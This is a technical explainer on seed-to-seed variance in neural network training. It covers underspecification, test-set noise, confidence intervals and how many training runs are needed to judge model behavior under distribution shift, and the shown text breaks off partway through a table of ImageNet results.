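# How many training runs are needed to characterize model behavior under distribution shift

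## Training runs as samples from a training procedure

Engineers usually test a machine-learning model on data much like its training data. In use, the data change, as when a camera has to work at night or a hospital buys a new scanner. The model then tends to make more mistakes, and how many more can depend on chance. Two models trained on the same data with the same settings, differing only in random seed, can score alike on ordinary test data and far apart on changed data. When this happens, a single model is weak evidence of how the training procedure behaves under changed conditions. The number of models an engineer needs to train and test depends on what they want to know about the procedure.

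The *training procedure* is everything that determines how training goes except the random choices: the data, the architecture (the layout of the network), the settings, and the rule for selecting the final model. A *run* is one complete execution of that procedure and produces one model. The *seed* is the number that fixes the random choices in a run.

### What is random in training

A neural network is a formula with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. Training starts from random weights and corrects them slightly after each small batch of examples. *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization* (2021) lists several sources of randomness in this process. The software draws the starting weights from a probability distribution and shuffles the training examples, often afresh for every pass through the data. It may also alter each example at random,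 for instance by cropping an image, which is called data augmentation. Some methods add randomness inside the network, such as dropout, which switches off random units during training. Language models can have fewer sources of randomness. In the training runs of *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), only the starting weights and the order of the data varied.

A seed can control all of these except hardware effects, because a computer's "random" numbers come from a generator that repeats the same sequence whenever it starts from the same seed. Graphics processors may add numbers in a varying order, and because they round as they go, the last digits vary too. In the software library that *Nondeterminism and Instability* examined, users could turn this variation off at a loss of about 15% in speed, but they could not control it with a seed. *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions*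 (2021) likewise found that models trained for 10,000 steps on ordinary processors, with every random choice fixed, ended with identical weights, while hardware effects elsewhere still produced differences.

Changing one bit of the starting weights can make two finished models disagree as much as two unrelated runs do. In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training*, Jordan (2023) repeated the earlier experiment that showed this and found that the result depends on how long training lasts.

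This is why statisticians would call a run a draw. In Jordan's notation, h ~ H_A: the training algorithm A, meaning everything except the seed, gives rise to a probability distribution H_A over possible models, and each run picks one model h from it. Nobody can look at that distribution directly. Researchers know it only through the runs they have paid for. Knopov and Shvai (2026), in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, write the same idea for scores:

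score of run s = μ + a_s

Here μ is the average score over all the runs the procedure could produce, and a_s is how far run s's score is above or below μ. The score in this equation is the model's true score, which it would get on unlimited test data. The typical size of a_s (its standard deviation, defined below) is the *between-run spread*.

### Distribution shift and stress tests

*Distribution shift* means that training data and test data follow different probability distributions. Test data are *in-distribution* if they come from the same source as the training data and *out-of-distribution* if they don't. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) sorts shifts by what changes. Under covariate shift, the inputs change but the right answer for any given input stays the same. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives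 the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and used at night, when contrast and brightness differ but pedestrians should still be labeled as pedestrians. Under label shift, some answers become more or less common, as when a disease spreads and appears in more scans. Under concept shift, the relation between inputs and answers changes, so the same input now has a different right answer.

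*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) uses the broader term *stress test* for evaluations that probe a model with specially designed inputs to check an explicit expectation about its behavior. The paper distinguishes three types. A shifted evaluation measures average performance on a new distribution, such as photographs with added noise. A stratified evaluation splits a standard test set into groups, for example by skin type, and compares their scores, so it needs no new data. A contrastive evaluation alters single inputs in ways that should not change the correct answer and checks whether the model's answer changes. In this report, a *shift metric* is any score from out-of-distribution data or a stress test.

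### Five runs and two scores

The five runs in the following table are invented. They come from one training procedure and differ only in their seeds. Each score is the percentage of correct answers, and both test sets are so large that luck in the choice of test examples plays no part. (With real test sets it does, and the scores then differ by more than the models do.)

| Run | In-distribution score | Shifted score |
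|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.1 | 71 |
| 2 | 94.3 | 63 |
| 3 | 94.0 | 69 |
| 4 | 94.4 | 52 |
| 5 | 94.2 | 75 |

The *mean* is the sum divided by the number of runs: 94.2 in-distribution and 66 under shift.

The *standard deviation* measures how far the runs typically lie from their mean. For the shifted scores, the distances are 5, −3, 3, −14 and 9, and their squares add up to 320. Dividing by 4, one less than the number of runs, gives 80, and the square root of 80 is 8.9 points. *Confidence limits, error bars and method comparison in molecular modeling. Part 1* explains that the divisor is n − 1 because the distances are measured from the mean of these five runs, not from the unknown true mean, so dividing by n would slightly understate the spread. The same calculation for the in-distribution scores gives 0.16 points, less than a fiftieth as much. Run 4 has the best in-distribution score and the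 worst shifted score, so an engineer who chose the run with the best in-distribution score would deploy a model that gets barely half of the shifted examples right.

Training runs that perform almost identically on familiar data can differ widely under distribution shift. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy, 2026) adapted a speech-recognition model six times with different seeds. The word error rates of the best and worst runs differed by 0.04 points on the familiar kind of recordings and by 8.57 points on a different collection, and the seed that did best on the familiar recordings did worst on the new ones. The difference is not always this large. On most datasets in *WILDS* (2020), a benchmark of shifts that occur in practice, runs varied only slightly more out-of-distribution than in-distribution, with average standard deviations of 2.6% and 2.0%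 respectively.

The *standard error* measures how precisely the runs determine the mean. It equals the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of runs, here 8.9/√5 = 4.0 points. People often confuse it with the standard deviation, and *On Using Standard Deviation or Standard Error of the Mean* (Habibzadeh, 2025) notes that some authors prefer the standard error because it is always smaller and makes their data look less variable. With a hundred runs, the standard error would drop to about 0.9 points, but the standard deviation would stay near 9, because training more models doesn't make them more alike.

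The *confidence interval* is a range around the estimated mean. Its half-width is the standard error times a multiplier that depends on the number of runs. A table from NIST (2015), the US standards agency, gives 2.78 for a 95% interval from five runs; with very many runs the multiplier falls to 1.96. The shifted mean is therefore 66 ± 11, or roughly 55 to 77, and the in-distribution mean is 94.2 ± 0.2. These multipliers are based on the assumption that scores roughly follow a bell curve. A bare "±" in a results table may stand for any of the three quantities. If it is one standard error from three runs, the range is only a 58% interval, according to *Common misconceptions about data analysis and statistics*.

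The 95% means that if many researchers each trained five fresh models and computed an interval this way, about 95% of their intervals would contain the true mean. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* stresses that this is a property of the long sequence of intervals, not of any single one. The interval also does not predict where the next run will fall. Run 4, at 52, is outside the range of 55 to 77 even though the interval was calculated correctly.

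Anyone who worries about runs like that one needs a *quantile*, the score below which a stated share of runs falls. The 50% quantile is the median, which for the shifted scores is 69. A *worst-case quantile* is much lower, such as the 5% quantile, which only one run in twenty falls below. Five runs are too few to locate it. A bell curve with mean 66 and standard deviation 8.9 would put it near 51, but that estimate depends mostly on the assumed curve and very little on the data. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, fine-tuned a model for Greek three times and changed only the seed. The runs scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. They suspected an occasional failure more than an even scatter, and their mean of 73.8 is more than 2 points from every score. If they had run only the two good seeds, they would have seen a difference of 0.2 points and concluded that the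 seed hardly mattered.

### Underspecification

D'Amour and colleagues gave the standard explanation for why runs that agree so closely on one test can disagree on another. A training procedure (they say "pipeline") is *underspecified* when it can return many different models with about equally good scores on held-out data, meaning data from the training distribution that the model did not see in training. Ordinary testing cannot tell these models apart, so details such as the seed determine which one a run produces. The models may have learned to rely on different things, in which case they behave differently on other data. A later summary, *How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning* (D'Amour and Heller, 2021), describes underspecification as a gap between the requirements that people have in mind for a model and those that training and validation enforce.

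The problem has the same structure as a system of equations with more unknowns than equations, where many solutions fit and nothing in the system favors one. D'Amour and colleagues illustrate it with a simple epidemic model that has two unknowns, the transmission rate β and the average number of days D that a person stays infectious. Early on, when almost everyone can still catch the disease, infections grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D, and the early case counts determine only that difference. Suppose the rate is 0.2 per day. Then β = 0.3 with D = 10 fits the counts, and so does β = 0.7 with D = 2. But the model predicts that about 30% of the population will be infected at the peak if D is 10, and less than 5% if D is 2. The forecast depends on the value of D at which the fitting program happens to start its search. Because both pairs already fit the early counts perfectly, choosing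 between them requires other information, such as medical data on how long patients stay infectious.

How much a single run can show depends on why the model fails under shift. An older explanation is that the training data conflict with the intended use. D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. Those marks predict the diagnosis in the training data, so any model that does as well as possible on such data has to use them, and retraining with another seed reproduces the defect. One run is enough to find a fault of this kind. If the procedure is underspecified, the faults differ from run to run, and a model that passes its stress test may have passed only because of its seed.

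They test for underspecification by retraining a model several times with small changes, such as a new seed, confirming that the runs score nearly alike in-distribution, and then putting all of them through stress tests. Where they have enough runs, they also check whether the shift metric tracks the small in-distribution differences that remain. If it does, the runs were not equally good to begin with. They found evidence of underspecification in every application they examined. They call the method conservative because a few seeds reach only some of the models that the procedure could return. Wide disagreement among those models is good evidence of underspecification, but close agreement is much weaker evidence that there is none.

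### Four meanings of "how many runs?"

Someone who asks how many runs are enough may want to know how the training procedure performs on average. *The MultiBERTs* (Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues, 2021), a study of 25 training runs of the language model BERT, treats the average over seeds as the natural summary of a procedure. The number of runs needed then depends on the spread between runs and on how wide a confidence interval is acceptable. In the invented table, five runs are plenty for estimating the in-distribution mean but leave the shifted mean uncertain by 11 points in either direction.

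The goal may instead be to estimate the spread between runs. A company that retrains its model every month wants to know how much next month's version may differ from this month's, and it can't learn that from a precise average. More runs give a better estimate of the spread but don't reduce it, and the precision of that estimate has to be calculated separately from the precision of the mean.

A sample of five training runs will usually miss a failure that occurs in one run in twenty. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) studied fifty training runs of small language models, ten at each of five sizes, and found the results largely stable. Two runs were outliers, both at the largest size, but a team that had trained only one model of that size would most likely have seen no problem. *Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) scores the spread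 across runs and the expected performance of the worst runs separately, and finds that the algorithms with the best median performance are not always the most reliable.

The question is usually whether method A holds up better under shift than method B. The number of runs needed then depends on the size of the difference relative to the spread between runs, and on the desired *power*, the probability that the experiment detects a difference of a stated size when it exists. Kirouane and Petrocheilos spent weeks interpreting differences between training recipes before they tried changing only the seed, which moved the score by 7.7 points, more than any recipe had. They liken skipping this check to comparing the lengths of two objects without first measuring one object twice to learn how precise the ruler is. Showing that two methods are equally good is harder and needs its own test, since a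 failure to find a difference may only mean that there were too few runs.

Even for one comparison, the number of training runs needed can change tenfold with the choice of score. Reveron-Fonseca (2026), in *Memory or a Clock?*, trained two kinds of game-playing agent with 30 seeds each and calculated how many seeds a researcher would need to detect a 10-point gap between them with 80% power. The researcher would need about ten seeds when comparing final success rates, but about a hundred when comparing yes-or-no verdicts, taken from the same 60 runs, on whether each agent had learned the task. The verdicts required more seeds because 76% of their variation came from chance in the evaluation rather than from differences between the trained agents.

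## Is the object of study the procedure or the deployed model?

These questions all concern a training procedure, but a hospital that installs a single model might argue that only that model's behavior matters. On this view, the hospital can test the model directly and should spend its money on test data rather than extra training runs.

In *Cross-validation*, Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021) distinguish the error of the model at hand from the average error of models that the same method would produce from fresh training sets. They think the first matters most to practitioners deploying a model, while the average may interest researchers comparing methods. *Bootstrapping the Cross-Validation Estimate* (2023) likewise treats the future performance of the model at hand as the relevant quantity in most applications.

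Direct testing also provides a statistical guarantee without a second training run. Suppose a model makes no mistakes on 300 cases drawn at random from those it will meet. If its true error rate were 1%, the chance of 300 correct answers in a row would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so the hospital can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 1%. Langford (2005), in *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification*, urged researchers to report this kind of bound, called the test set bound, with their results. The calculation doesn't depend on the seed or on how training went. With 10,000 cases and a score of 90%, the 95% interval is about ±0.6 points, no matter how much scores would vary across other runs of the same procedure.

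### Retraining and small test sets

Teams retrain most models when new data arrive or when they fix a bug, and each retraining is a new draw from the training procedure. The hospital should test each version, as a defender of the one-model argument can answer. But the team can't learn how likely next year's version is to fail from the one version that passed this year, because that probability is a property of the procedure.

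A single released model can also turn into many deployed ones. Developers often fine-tune a public language model such as BERT, training it further on data for their own task. D'Amour and colleagues fine-tuned five BERT models 20 times each to rate how similar two sentences are. The ratings from all 100 resulting models had similar correlations with human judgments, between 0.87 and 0.90. But the correlation between each model's gender associations for professions and the real share of women in those professions ranged from 0.3 to 0.7, so a company that had tested one model for these associations would know little about them in the other 99. What counts as the procedure depends on what people will repeat. If every product starts from the same released model, only the fine-tuning varies, and Knopov and Shvai note that a comparison that reuses one pretrained model estimates a narrower quantity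 than one that repeats the pretraining.

The hospital can test its model directly only if it has data to spare. Teams with little data often use cross-validation instead. They split the data into, say, ten parts and train ten models, each on nine of the parts, testing each model on the part it did not see. They then train a final model on all the data but do not test it, and instead report the average score of the other ten. Bates and colleagues showed for ordinary linear regression that this average is a better estimate of how the procedure performs across many training sets than of how the final model performs. Many practitioners evaluate their procedure this way while believing they have evaluated their model.

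Models that nobody deploys can even improve the estimate for the one that somebody does. Pan, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *A Honest Cross-Validation Estimator for Prediction Performance*, combine a model's own test score x with the average score m of sibling models, trained in the same way on other random splits of the data:

estimate = (x/σ² + m/τ²) / (1/σ² + 1/τ²)

Here σ is the standard error of the model's own score and τ is the spread between siblings. Suppose a model scores 86 on a small test set with a standard error of 3 points, while its many siblings average 80 with a spread of 1 point. The formula gives 80.6, because a lucky test set is much more likely than a true score of 86 from this procedure. If the test set were large enough to reduce the standard error to 0.3 points, the estimate would be 85.5, and the siblings' scores would hardly affect it. In an experiment on predicting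 bicycle rentals, with 80 training and 220 test records, the average error of the estimate was 2,050 for direct testing, 2,040 for the siblings' average and 1,940 for the formula's combination of the two. The combination reduced the error by only about 5%, and with plenty of test data direct testing did about as well.

### Shifts that nobody tested

A larger difficulty is that a test covers only the conditions included in it. D'Amour and colleagues compare an ordinary test to a contract about average performance on future data from the same source. They trained ten models to detect eye disease in photographs of the retina, changing only the random starting weights at fine-tuning. The training photographs came from four types of camera. The models' scores varied more on a fifth type than on the standard test set, and the smaller number of photographs (287 against 3,712) did not easily explain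 the difference. Two of the models had nearly identical calibration (how well predicted probabilities match actual frequencies of disease) on all four familiar cameras but differed markedly on the fifth. A clinic that tested either model only on the four cameras would have had a correct result for those cameras but no indication of how well calibrated the model was on the fifth.

The clinic could test the fifth camera too if it knew about it in advance, but success on the shifts it anticipated would be poor evidence about the rest. In another experiment, D'Amour and colleagues fine-tuned 100 BERT models to judge whether one sentence follows from another and scored them on twelve stress tests, with inputs such as misspelled words or added negations. Correlations between scores on different kinds of tests ranged from −0.3 to 0.5, with most between −0.2 and 0.2. A model that did well on misspellings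 was not much more likely than the others to do well on numbers.

Extra runs help here because disagreements between them reveal errors even when nobody knows the right answers. If two models give different labels to the same image, at least one of them is wrong. Pairs of image classifiers that differed only in seed disagreed on 24.5% of ordinary photographs and on 50.9% of photographs from ObjectNet, a collection that shows the same kinds of objects in unusual settings. A developer could therefore tell, without labeling any of the ObjectNet images, that the two models in a pair were wrong on at least 25% of them on average. This bound is loose, since the models were wrong on about 74%. Agreement would not have shown that the models were right, because runs can share a fault.

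Disagreement between runs also shows where a training procedure is underspecified. One of the models that D'Amour and colleagues studied predicts acute kidney injury from hospital records. Hospitals run routine blood tests in the morning and order extra ones for patients who need closer monitoring, so the timing and choice of tests help predict risk, but they reflect hospital routine more than physiology. The researchers shifted the recorded times and deleted blood tests that had no direct bearing on the diagnosis. Two models that differed only in seed then reversed many of their decisions, mostly at different points in the records. Testing either model alone would have revealed that it relied on hospital routine, but comparing them also showed that the data did not determine how heavily a model relied on it. This suggested that the developers could reduce the reliance without hurting performance.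 In a preliminary check, a version trained without time stamps did just as well on ordinary test data.

The one-model argument does hold when the model is frozen and its owner can test it on a large random sample of the data it will process. For example, an archive might use one model to transcribe ten million letters, all already scanned. The staff can check a random sample of 5,000 transcriptions by hand and estimate the error rate for the whole collection to within a percentage point or two. The data will not shift, and a second training run would add almost nothing.

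### Three targets of inference

Much of the disagreement over repeated runs disappears once people state what they want to draw conclusions about. If it is one trained model on one test set, the score is a fact, and extending it to future cases from the same source requires only enough test examples. If it is the training procedure on that test set, the result varies from run to run, and only more runs can estimate it more precisely. Conclusions about the procedure on a wider population, or under new kinds of shift, require both more runs and more varied test data.

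Suppose a hospital is choosing between two suppliers' frozen models for finding tumors in scans. It should collect a large sample of recent scans from its own scanner, have radiologists label them, and run both models on all of them. It doesn't need to retrain the better model with new seeds, because the hospital would mainly learn about models it isn't going to install. A researcher who recommends a training method has to train each method several times and test it on scans from several hospitals, because readers will train their own models, with their own seeds, for their own scanners. Labeling another 20,000 scans from one hospital would give a more precise estimate of how one model performs there, but that model may have had a lucky or unlucky seed.

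Both the procedure and the trained model are legitimate objects of study. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022), a review of language-processing research, distinguishes studies of a single trained model from studies of the procedures that produce models, and notes that many researchers have examined one language model released in 2018. Their findings are about that model, and D'Amour and colleagues likewise ask readers to treat individual stress-test results as statements about particular trained models, not about architectures or learning algorithms.

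The choice of target can change the conclusion drawn from the same data. Sellam and colleagues compared two ways of reducing gender bias in BERT with text in which they had randomly swapped pronouns such as "he" and "she". They trained 25 existing models a little further on this text and trained 25 new ones on it from scratch. On a test covering 60 occupations, the average bias score was 0.256 for further training and 0.192 for training from scratch. They then resampled their results 1,000 times and counted how often this ranking reversed. When they resampled only the runs, it reversed in 0.5% of samples, which is strong evidence of a difference between the two procedures on this test. When they resampled only the occupations, it reversed in 5.3%. A claim about the procedures and occupations in general requires resampling both, and the ranking then reversed in 13.2% of samples, too often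 to establish a difference.

Even the last figure applies only to occupations like the 60 in the test. Knopov and Shvai separate two reasons why a difference between methods on one test set may not carry over. One method may happen to suit the particular test items. Resampling the items, as Sellam and colleagues did, accounts for this. Or the method may suit the benchmark as a whole, including how its data was collected and labeled. More runs don't reduce this second effect, and neither the spread between runs nor fresh items from the same benchmark reveals it. For example, a hundred runs on blurred photographs give no evidence of how a method handles a new camera. To account for this effect, researchers need several benchmarks or an explicit model of how benchmarks differ.

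### False claims that one method is better

Research papers mostly make claims about methods, but many support them with only one model per method. This mismatch has been a concern since at least Dietterich (1998), *Approximate Statistical Tests for Comparing Supervised Classification Learning Algorithms*, which recommended different tests depending on whether a researcher can run an algorithm only once or ten times.

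Reimers and Gurevych (2018), in *Why Comparing Single Performance Scores Does Not Allow to Draw Conclusions*, compared a method with itself. For each of seven language tasks, they trained 100,000 models that differed only in seed, divided them at random into two groups, and tested pairs of models from opposite groups for a significant difference. Since the method was the same, at most 5% of pairs should have differed significantly, but between 11% and 34% did, depending on the task. The test was a sound way to check whether one model would beat the other on more text of the same kind, and often one would. However, a significant difference between two models does not show that the better one came from a better method.

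*False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?* (Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues, 2025) examined 347 papers from a leading conference, some on image classification and others on segmentation, which means outlining structures such as tumors. The typical lead over the next-best method was 0.01, or one point, and the median test set had 500 images for classification and 62 for segmentation. From such figures, the study estimated the probability that the winning method was not truly better. This probability exceeded 5% in 86% of the classification papers and 53% of the segmentation papers. The estimate accounted only for chance in which images were in the test set, so in this analysis test sets eight to ten times larger would have been enough to support a one-point lead.

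Sanchez, Macias Gordaliza and Bach Cuadra (2025), in *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority*, added the luck of the seed. For segmentation, the squared standard error of the difference between methods A and B becomes

SE² = (s_A² + s_B² − 2·r·s_A·s_B)/n + δ_A² + δ_B²

The fraction is the original formula. In it, s is how much a method's score varies from image to image, r is the correlation between the two methods' scores, and n is the number of test images. The new terms use δ, the standard deviation of a method's score across seeds, which Sanchez and colleagues set to 0.01. Only the fraction shrinks as the test set grows. With their values for the other quantities (s = 0.197, r = 0.67), a method that leads by one point has the following probability of not being truly better:

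| Test images | Luck of the test images only | With a seed standard deviation of one point |
|---|---|---|
| 62 | 31% | 34% |
| 1,000 | 2% | 25% |
| 10,000 | under 0.1% | 24% |
| Unlimited | 0% | 24% |

More test data can't lower the risk below 24%, because two independent seeds, each with a standard deviation of 0.01, give the difference a standard deviation of √(0.01² + 0.01²) = 0.014. The one-point lead is only 0.7 times that, and a bell curve has 24% of its area beyond 0.7 standard deviations on one side. Even with unlimited test data, the lead would have to be 2.3 points to bring the risk down to 5%. For real test sets, Sanchez and colleagues conclude that a lead should exceed 3 points, or 4 for segmentation with fewer than 100 test images. Averaging several training runs of each method also lowers the risk, because it divides the seed variances by the number of runs. The hospital choosing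 between two frozen models should leave those variances out, because it isn't comparing the methods that produced them.

Sanchez and colleagues warn that their value for δ comes from small datasets. The studies behind it used 32 to 537 training cases and 16 to 188 test cases, and reported seed standard deviations between 0.2 and 2.4 points. They expect the overall spread to be smaller on larger datasets, so the simulation may overstate the problem there, although the spread within groups of patients could remain substantial. When only a single pair of models is compared, the lead needed is about 2.3 times the seed standard deviation, even with unlimited test data. That is half a point at the low end of their range and 5.6 points at the high end. For the invented procedure with a spread of 8.9 points under shift, it would be 21 points.

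## Real differences between runs and noise from the test set

Two equally good models rarely get the same score, because any test set contains borderline examples that one of them happens to get right and the other happens to get wrong. This kind of luck may also have inflated the seed standard deviations that Sanchez and colleagues collected from small test sets. The score that a researcher observes therefore has three parts:

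observed score of run s = μ + a_s + e_s

The procedure's average μ and the run effect a_s are the same as before, and the new term e_s is the *test-set noise*. Knopov and Shvai call this a two-level model because both training and testing involve chance. A larger test set shrinks only e_s, and halving it takes four times as many examples. More runs average out both a_s and e_s.

Researchers usually score all runs on the same test set, which may by chance be a little easier or harder than the data it represents. This shifts all the scores together, so the offset doesn't show in the differences between runs, and averaging over more runs can't remove it. It does cancel in a comparison of two methods if it affects both equally.

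The next table shows standard errors of the estimated average accuracy, in points. The numbers are invented and assume a procedure with 90% average accuracy and a between-run spread of 2 points. With 400 test examples, the standard deviation is 1.1 points for the test-set noise and 1.0 for the common offset. With 10,000 examples, both are about 0.2.

| Runs | 400 test examples | 10,000 test examples |
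|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| 25 | 1.1 | 0.45 |

Using 25 times as much test data hardly helps a researcher who has only one run, because the uncertainty from differences between runs remains. With 25 runs, the small test set becomes the main source of uncertainty.

### Estimating the true spread

The standard deviation of observed scores includes both real differences between runs and noise from the test set, so on average it overstates the real differences. Jordan (2023) proved this in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets* and derived a correction, which uses variances (squared standard deviations) and requires a record of which examples each run got wrong.

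If a share ε of all runs gets a test example wrong, a run's error on that example, counted as 1 if wrong and 0 if right, has variance ε(1 − ε). If errors on different examples are independent, so that failing on one doesn't change a run's chances on the next, the variance of the score on n examples is the sum of their ε(1 − ε) values divided by n². Runs that are equally good overall should vary in score by about this much.

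If some runs are truly better than others, errors go together, because a weak run fails more often on many examples at once. Covariance measures this tendency for a pair of examples. The observed variance of the score is the sum of the n single-example variances and the n(n − 1) covariances between different examples, all divided by n². A run's true score is an average over unlimited examples, where pairs outnumber single examples so heavily that only the covariances count. The true variance between runs is therefore the average covariance. To find it, subtract the single-example part from the observed variance and rescale what is left, so that it is divided by the number of pairs and not by n²:

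true variance = n/(n − 1) × (observed variance − variance expected from independent errors)

This estimate is unbiased, meaning it is right on average over many possible test sets. It applies to any score that is an average over examples.

Jordan trained a small network 60,000 times on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes with 10,000 test images. Each run lasted 64 epochs (passes through the training data), and the average accuracy was 94.42%. The standard deviation between runs was 0.149 points, and independent errors alone would have produced 0.145. Real differences between runs therefore had a standard deviation of √(0.149² − 0.145²) ≈ 0.034 points, which Jordan gives as 0.033 from unrounded values. A typical run scored about 15 images above or below the average, but its true accuracy differed from the average by only about 3 images in 10,000. Test-set noise made up 95% of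 the observed variance.

The errors confirm this, because they were almost independent from one image to another. Of the 60,000 runs, 36.2% classified one image correctly and 60.7% classified another correctly. If the two results were independent, 21.97% of runs should have got both right, and 21.83% did. Among almost 50 million pairs of test images, only five deviated from independence by more than 2 percentage points.

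The subtraction is error-prone when the two numbers are nearly equal. With 1,000 runs instead of 60,000, chance would typically change the observed variance by about 4.5%, almost as much as the 5% that was real. A large true spread is much easier to detect, and even two runs allow a rough check. If exactly one of the two models is right on a share D of the n examples, the noise in the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of about √(D/n). Suppose two runs score 81% and 75% on 2,000 night photographs, and exactly one is right on 20% of them. The standard deviation is then √(0.2/2000), or 1 point, so the 6-point gap reflects a real difference between the models.

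### Predicting test-set noise

For binary classifiers, Jordan also found a way to predict the noise without retraining. It depends on class-wise calibration, a regularity that Jiang and colleagues discovered in 2021. Class-wise calibration means that if 30 to 40% of runs label each image in some group "cat", then 30 to 40% of those images are cats.

Suppose a share q of runs calls an example positive. Under calibration, the example is in fact positive with probability q. A run is wrong if it answers "positive" and the truth is negative, or the reverse, and the two cases together have probability 2q(1 − q). The variance of the error across runs is q(1 − q) whatever the truth is, exactly half as much. When true differences between runs are negligible, this gives a simple rule:

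variance of the score across runs ≈ error rate / (2n)

Jordan tested the rule on 511 two-class tasks, made by dividing the ten CIFAR-10 classes into two groups in every possible way, and found a fit of R² = 0.996. With k classes, calibration guarantees only a minimum variance of error rate/(nk).

The textbook binomial variance, error rate × (1 − error rate)/n, is about twice as large as the rule's variance when errors are rare. Suppose that every run gets 80 of 100 test examples right and has an independent 50% chance of getting each of the other 20 right. The average error rate is 10%. The number of errors has variance 20 × ¼ = 5, so scores vary with a standard deviation of 2.2 points, as the rule predicts. The binomial formula gives 3 points because it also allows for the chance that a new test set would contain more or fewer hard examples. Runs that share a test set don't have this extra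 variation, since they all face the same 20 hard examples.

The binomial formula is correct for a hospital that wants to know how far one model's test score may lie from its accuracy on future patients. It is the wrong formula for a researcher who wants to know how much runs should differ on one test set. On CIFAR-10, it overstated that variance by a factor of about 2.5. Knopov and Shvai found a factor of 3.6 for 25 BERT models classifying 872 sentences as positive or negative. All 25 models were right on 82% of the sentences, which left little room for their scores to differ. A researcher who added the binomial variance to the observed variance when planning a comparison would train 20 runs per method when 5 were enough. Subtracting it from the observed variance, as if it were the noise between runs, would give a negative estimate of the true variance. On shifted data, the same mistake could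 hide real differences between runs.

The rule for calibrated classifiers can also fail under shift. Calibration implies that two runs disagree as often as a single run is wrong. On the ObjectNet photographs, D'Amour and colleagues' classifiers were wrong far more often than they disagreed, so they can't have been calibrated on those images. Jordan's correction doesn't require calibration, because it uses each example's observed error rate.

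Language models add another source of noise because one fixed model can give different answers to the same question. Wang (2025) calls this prediction noise in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, and found that it usually exceeds the noise from the choice of questions when two models answer the same ones. On MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, it was typically more than twice as large. Averaging several answers per question reduces prediction noise. Jordan's correction removes it if the model draws its answers to different questions independently, because independent draws add no covariance. A researcher who does neither may mistake a lucky set of answers for a better training run.

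### Lucky seeds on a second test set

Picard's *Torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need* (2021) drew attention to how much seeds matter on CIFAR-10. Accuracy differed by 1.3 points between some pairs of seeds, while the two leading methods on the benchmark had been less than 1 point apart for most of its history. Jordan asked whether the lucky seeds had produced better models or only models that happened to score well on that test set.

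He split the 10,000 test images into two halves and scored every run on both. A truly better model should do well on both. He repeated this for four training lengths, with 60,000 runs each. After short training, runs that did well on one half also tended to do well on the other. After 64 epochs, this relation had almost disappeared. The best run on the first half was not above average on the second, and the top quarter of runs on the first half beat the average on the second by only 0.02 points.

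The two-level model predicts this result. The correlation between the halves should equal the true variance divided by the sum of the true variance and the noise variance of one half. Halving the number of images raises the standard deviation of the noise from 0.145 to 0.205 points. With a true standard deviation of 0.033 points, the correlation should be about 0.03.

Jordan concluded that in standard training all seeds perform nearly equally well on the distribution the test set was drawn from, even though their test scores differ. A developer who retrains many times and keeps the model with the best test score therefore gains almost nothing on new data from that distribution. On this view, one run is enough to estimate a configuration's average accuracy, apart from noise from the test set.

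The claim is only about average accuracy. The seed hardly changes how many images a model gets wrong, but it does change which ones. After 128 epochs, two runs with different seeds still gave different answers on 5.19% of the test images.

### Unstable training and other scores

Even for average accuracy on familiar data, the claim depends on stable training. When Jordan stopped training after 4 epochs, the true spread was 0.52 points, about 16 times as large as after 64. Doubling the best learning rate (the size of the correction steps) increased the estimated true variance fivefold but raised the observed standard deviation only from 0.148 to 0.168 points, a change that would be hard to notice in the raw scores.

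Jordan also fine-tuned two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each to judge whether two sentences have the same meaning. For the smaller model, the observed standard deviation was 0.80 points and the true spread was 0.21, so most of the variation was noise from the test set. For the larger model, they were 2.24 and 2.08. Fine-tuning the larger model was unstable, and its higher-scoring seeds did produce better models. Kirouane and Petrocheilos likewise found that their Greek model varied about twice as much between training runs as expected from the usual error bar for a finite test set, although they had only three runs.

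For image generators, longer training may not remove the differences between runs. *The FID Lottery* (2026) measured these differences with FID, a score for how far the statistics of generated images are from those of real ones. It compared the average scores of models trained with different seeds, to separate the spread between models from random variation in the images each model generates. Over 1.8 million additional training steps, the average FID fell by a factor of 1.7 to 2 and the spread between runs fell by about the same factor, so the spread stayed at roughly 1 to 2% of the score.

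Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, repeated the split-half test with a stress test. Their score, certified robustness, is the share of images for which a program can prove that no change below a set size would alter the network's answer. They trained ten networks to read handwritten digits. Accuracy had a standard deviation of only 0.057 points, partly because they stopped each run once it reached 99.4%, but certified robustness varied by up to 28.9 points. Robustness scores on two sets of 50 images had a correlation of at least 0.97, so the variation was not due to luck with the test images. For accuracy, Le and Cao cite a correlation of 0.03 from Jordan's experiment. The images came from the ordinary test set, so runs can differ greatly in a property that accuracy doesn't measure even when the data have not shifted.

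In a second task, recognizing frost in pictures of Mars, the correlation ranged from 0.31 to 0.83, depending on the size of the change. Le and Cao take this as a warning that a seed that does well on one set of images may not do well on new ones. But ten networks are too few to establish this, since a 95% interval around the lowest correlation runs from about −0.4 to 0.8.

### The true spread under distribution shift

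Jordan's most important exception is distribution shift. He trained 1,000 copies of ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. He then estimated the between-run spread, with test-set noise removed, on five test sets:

| Test set | Relation to the training data | True spread (points) |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet validation set | same source | 0.034 |
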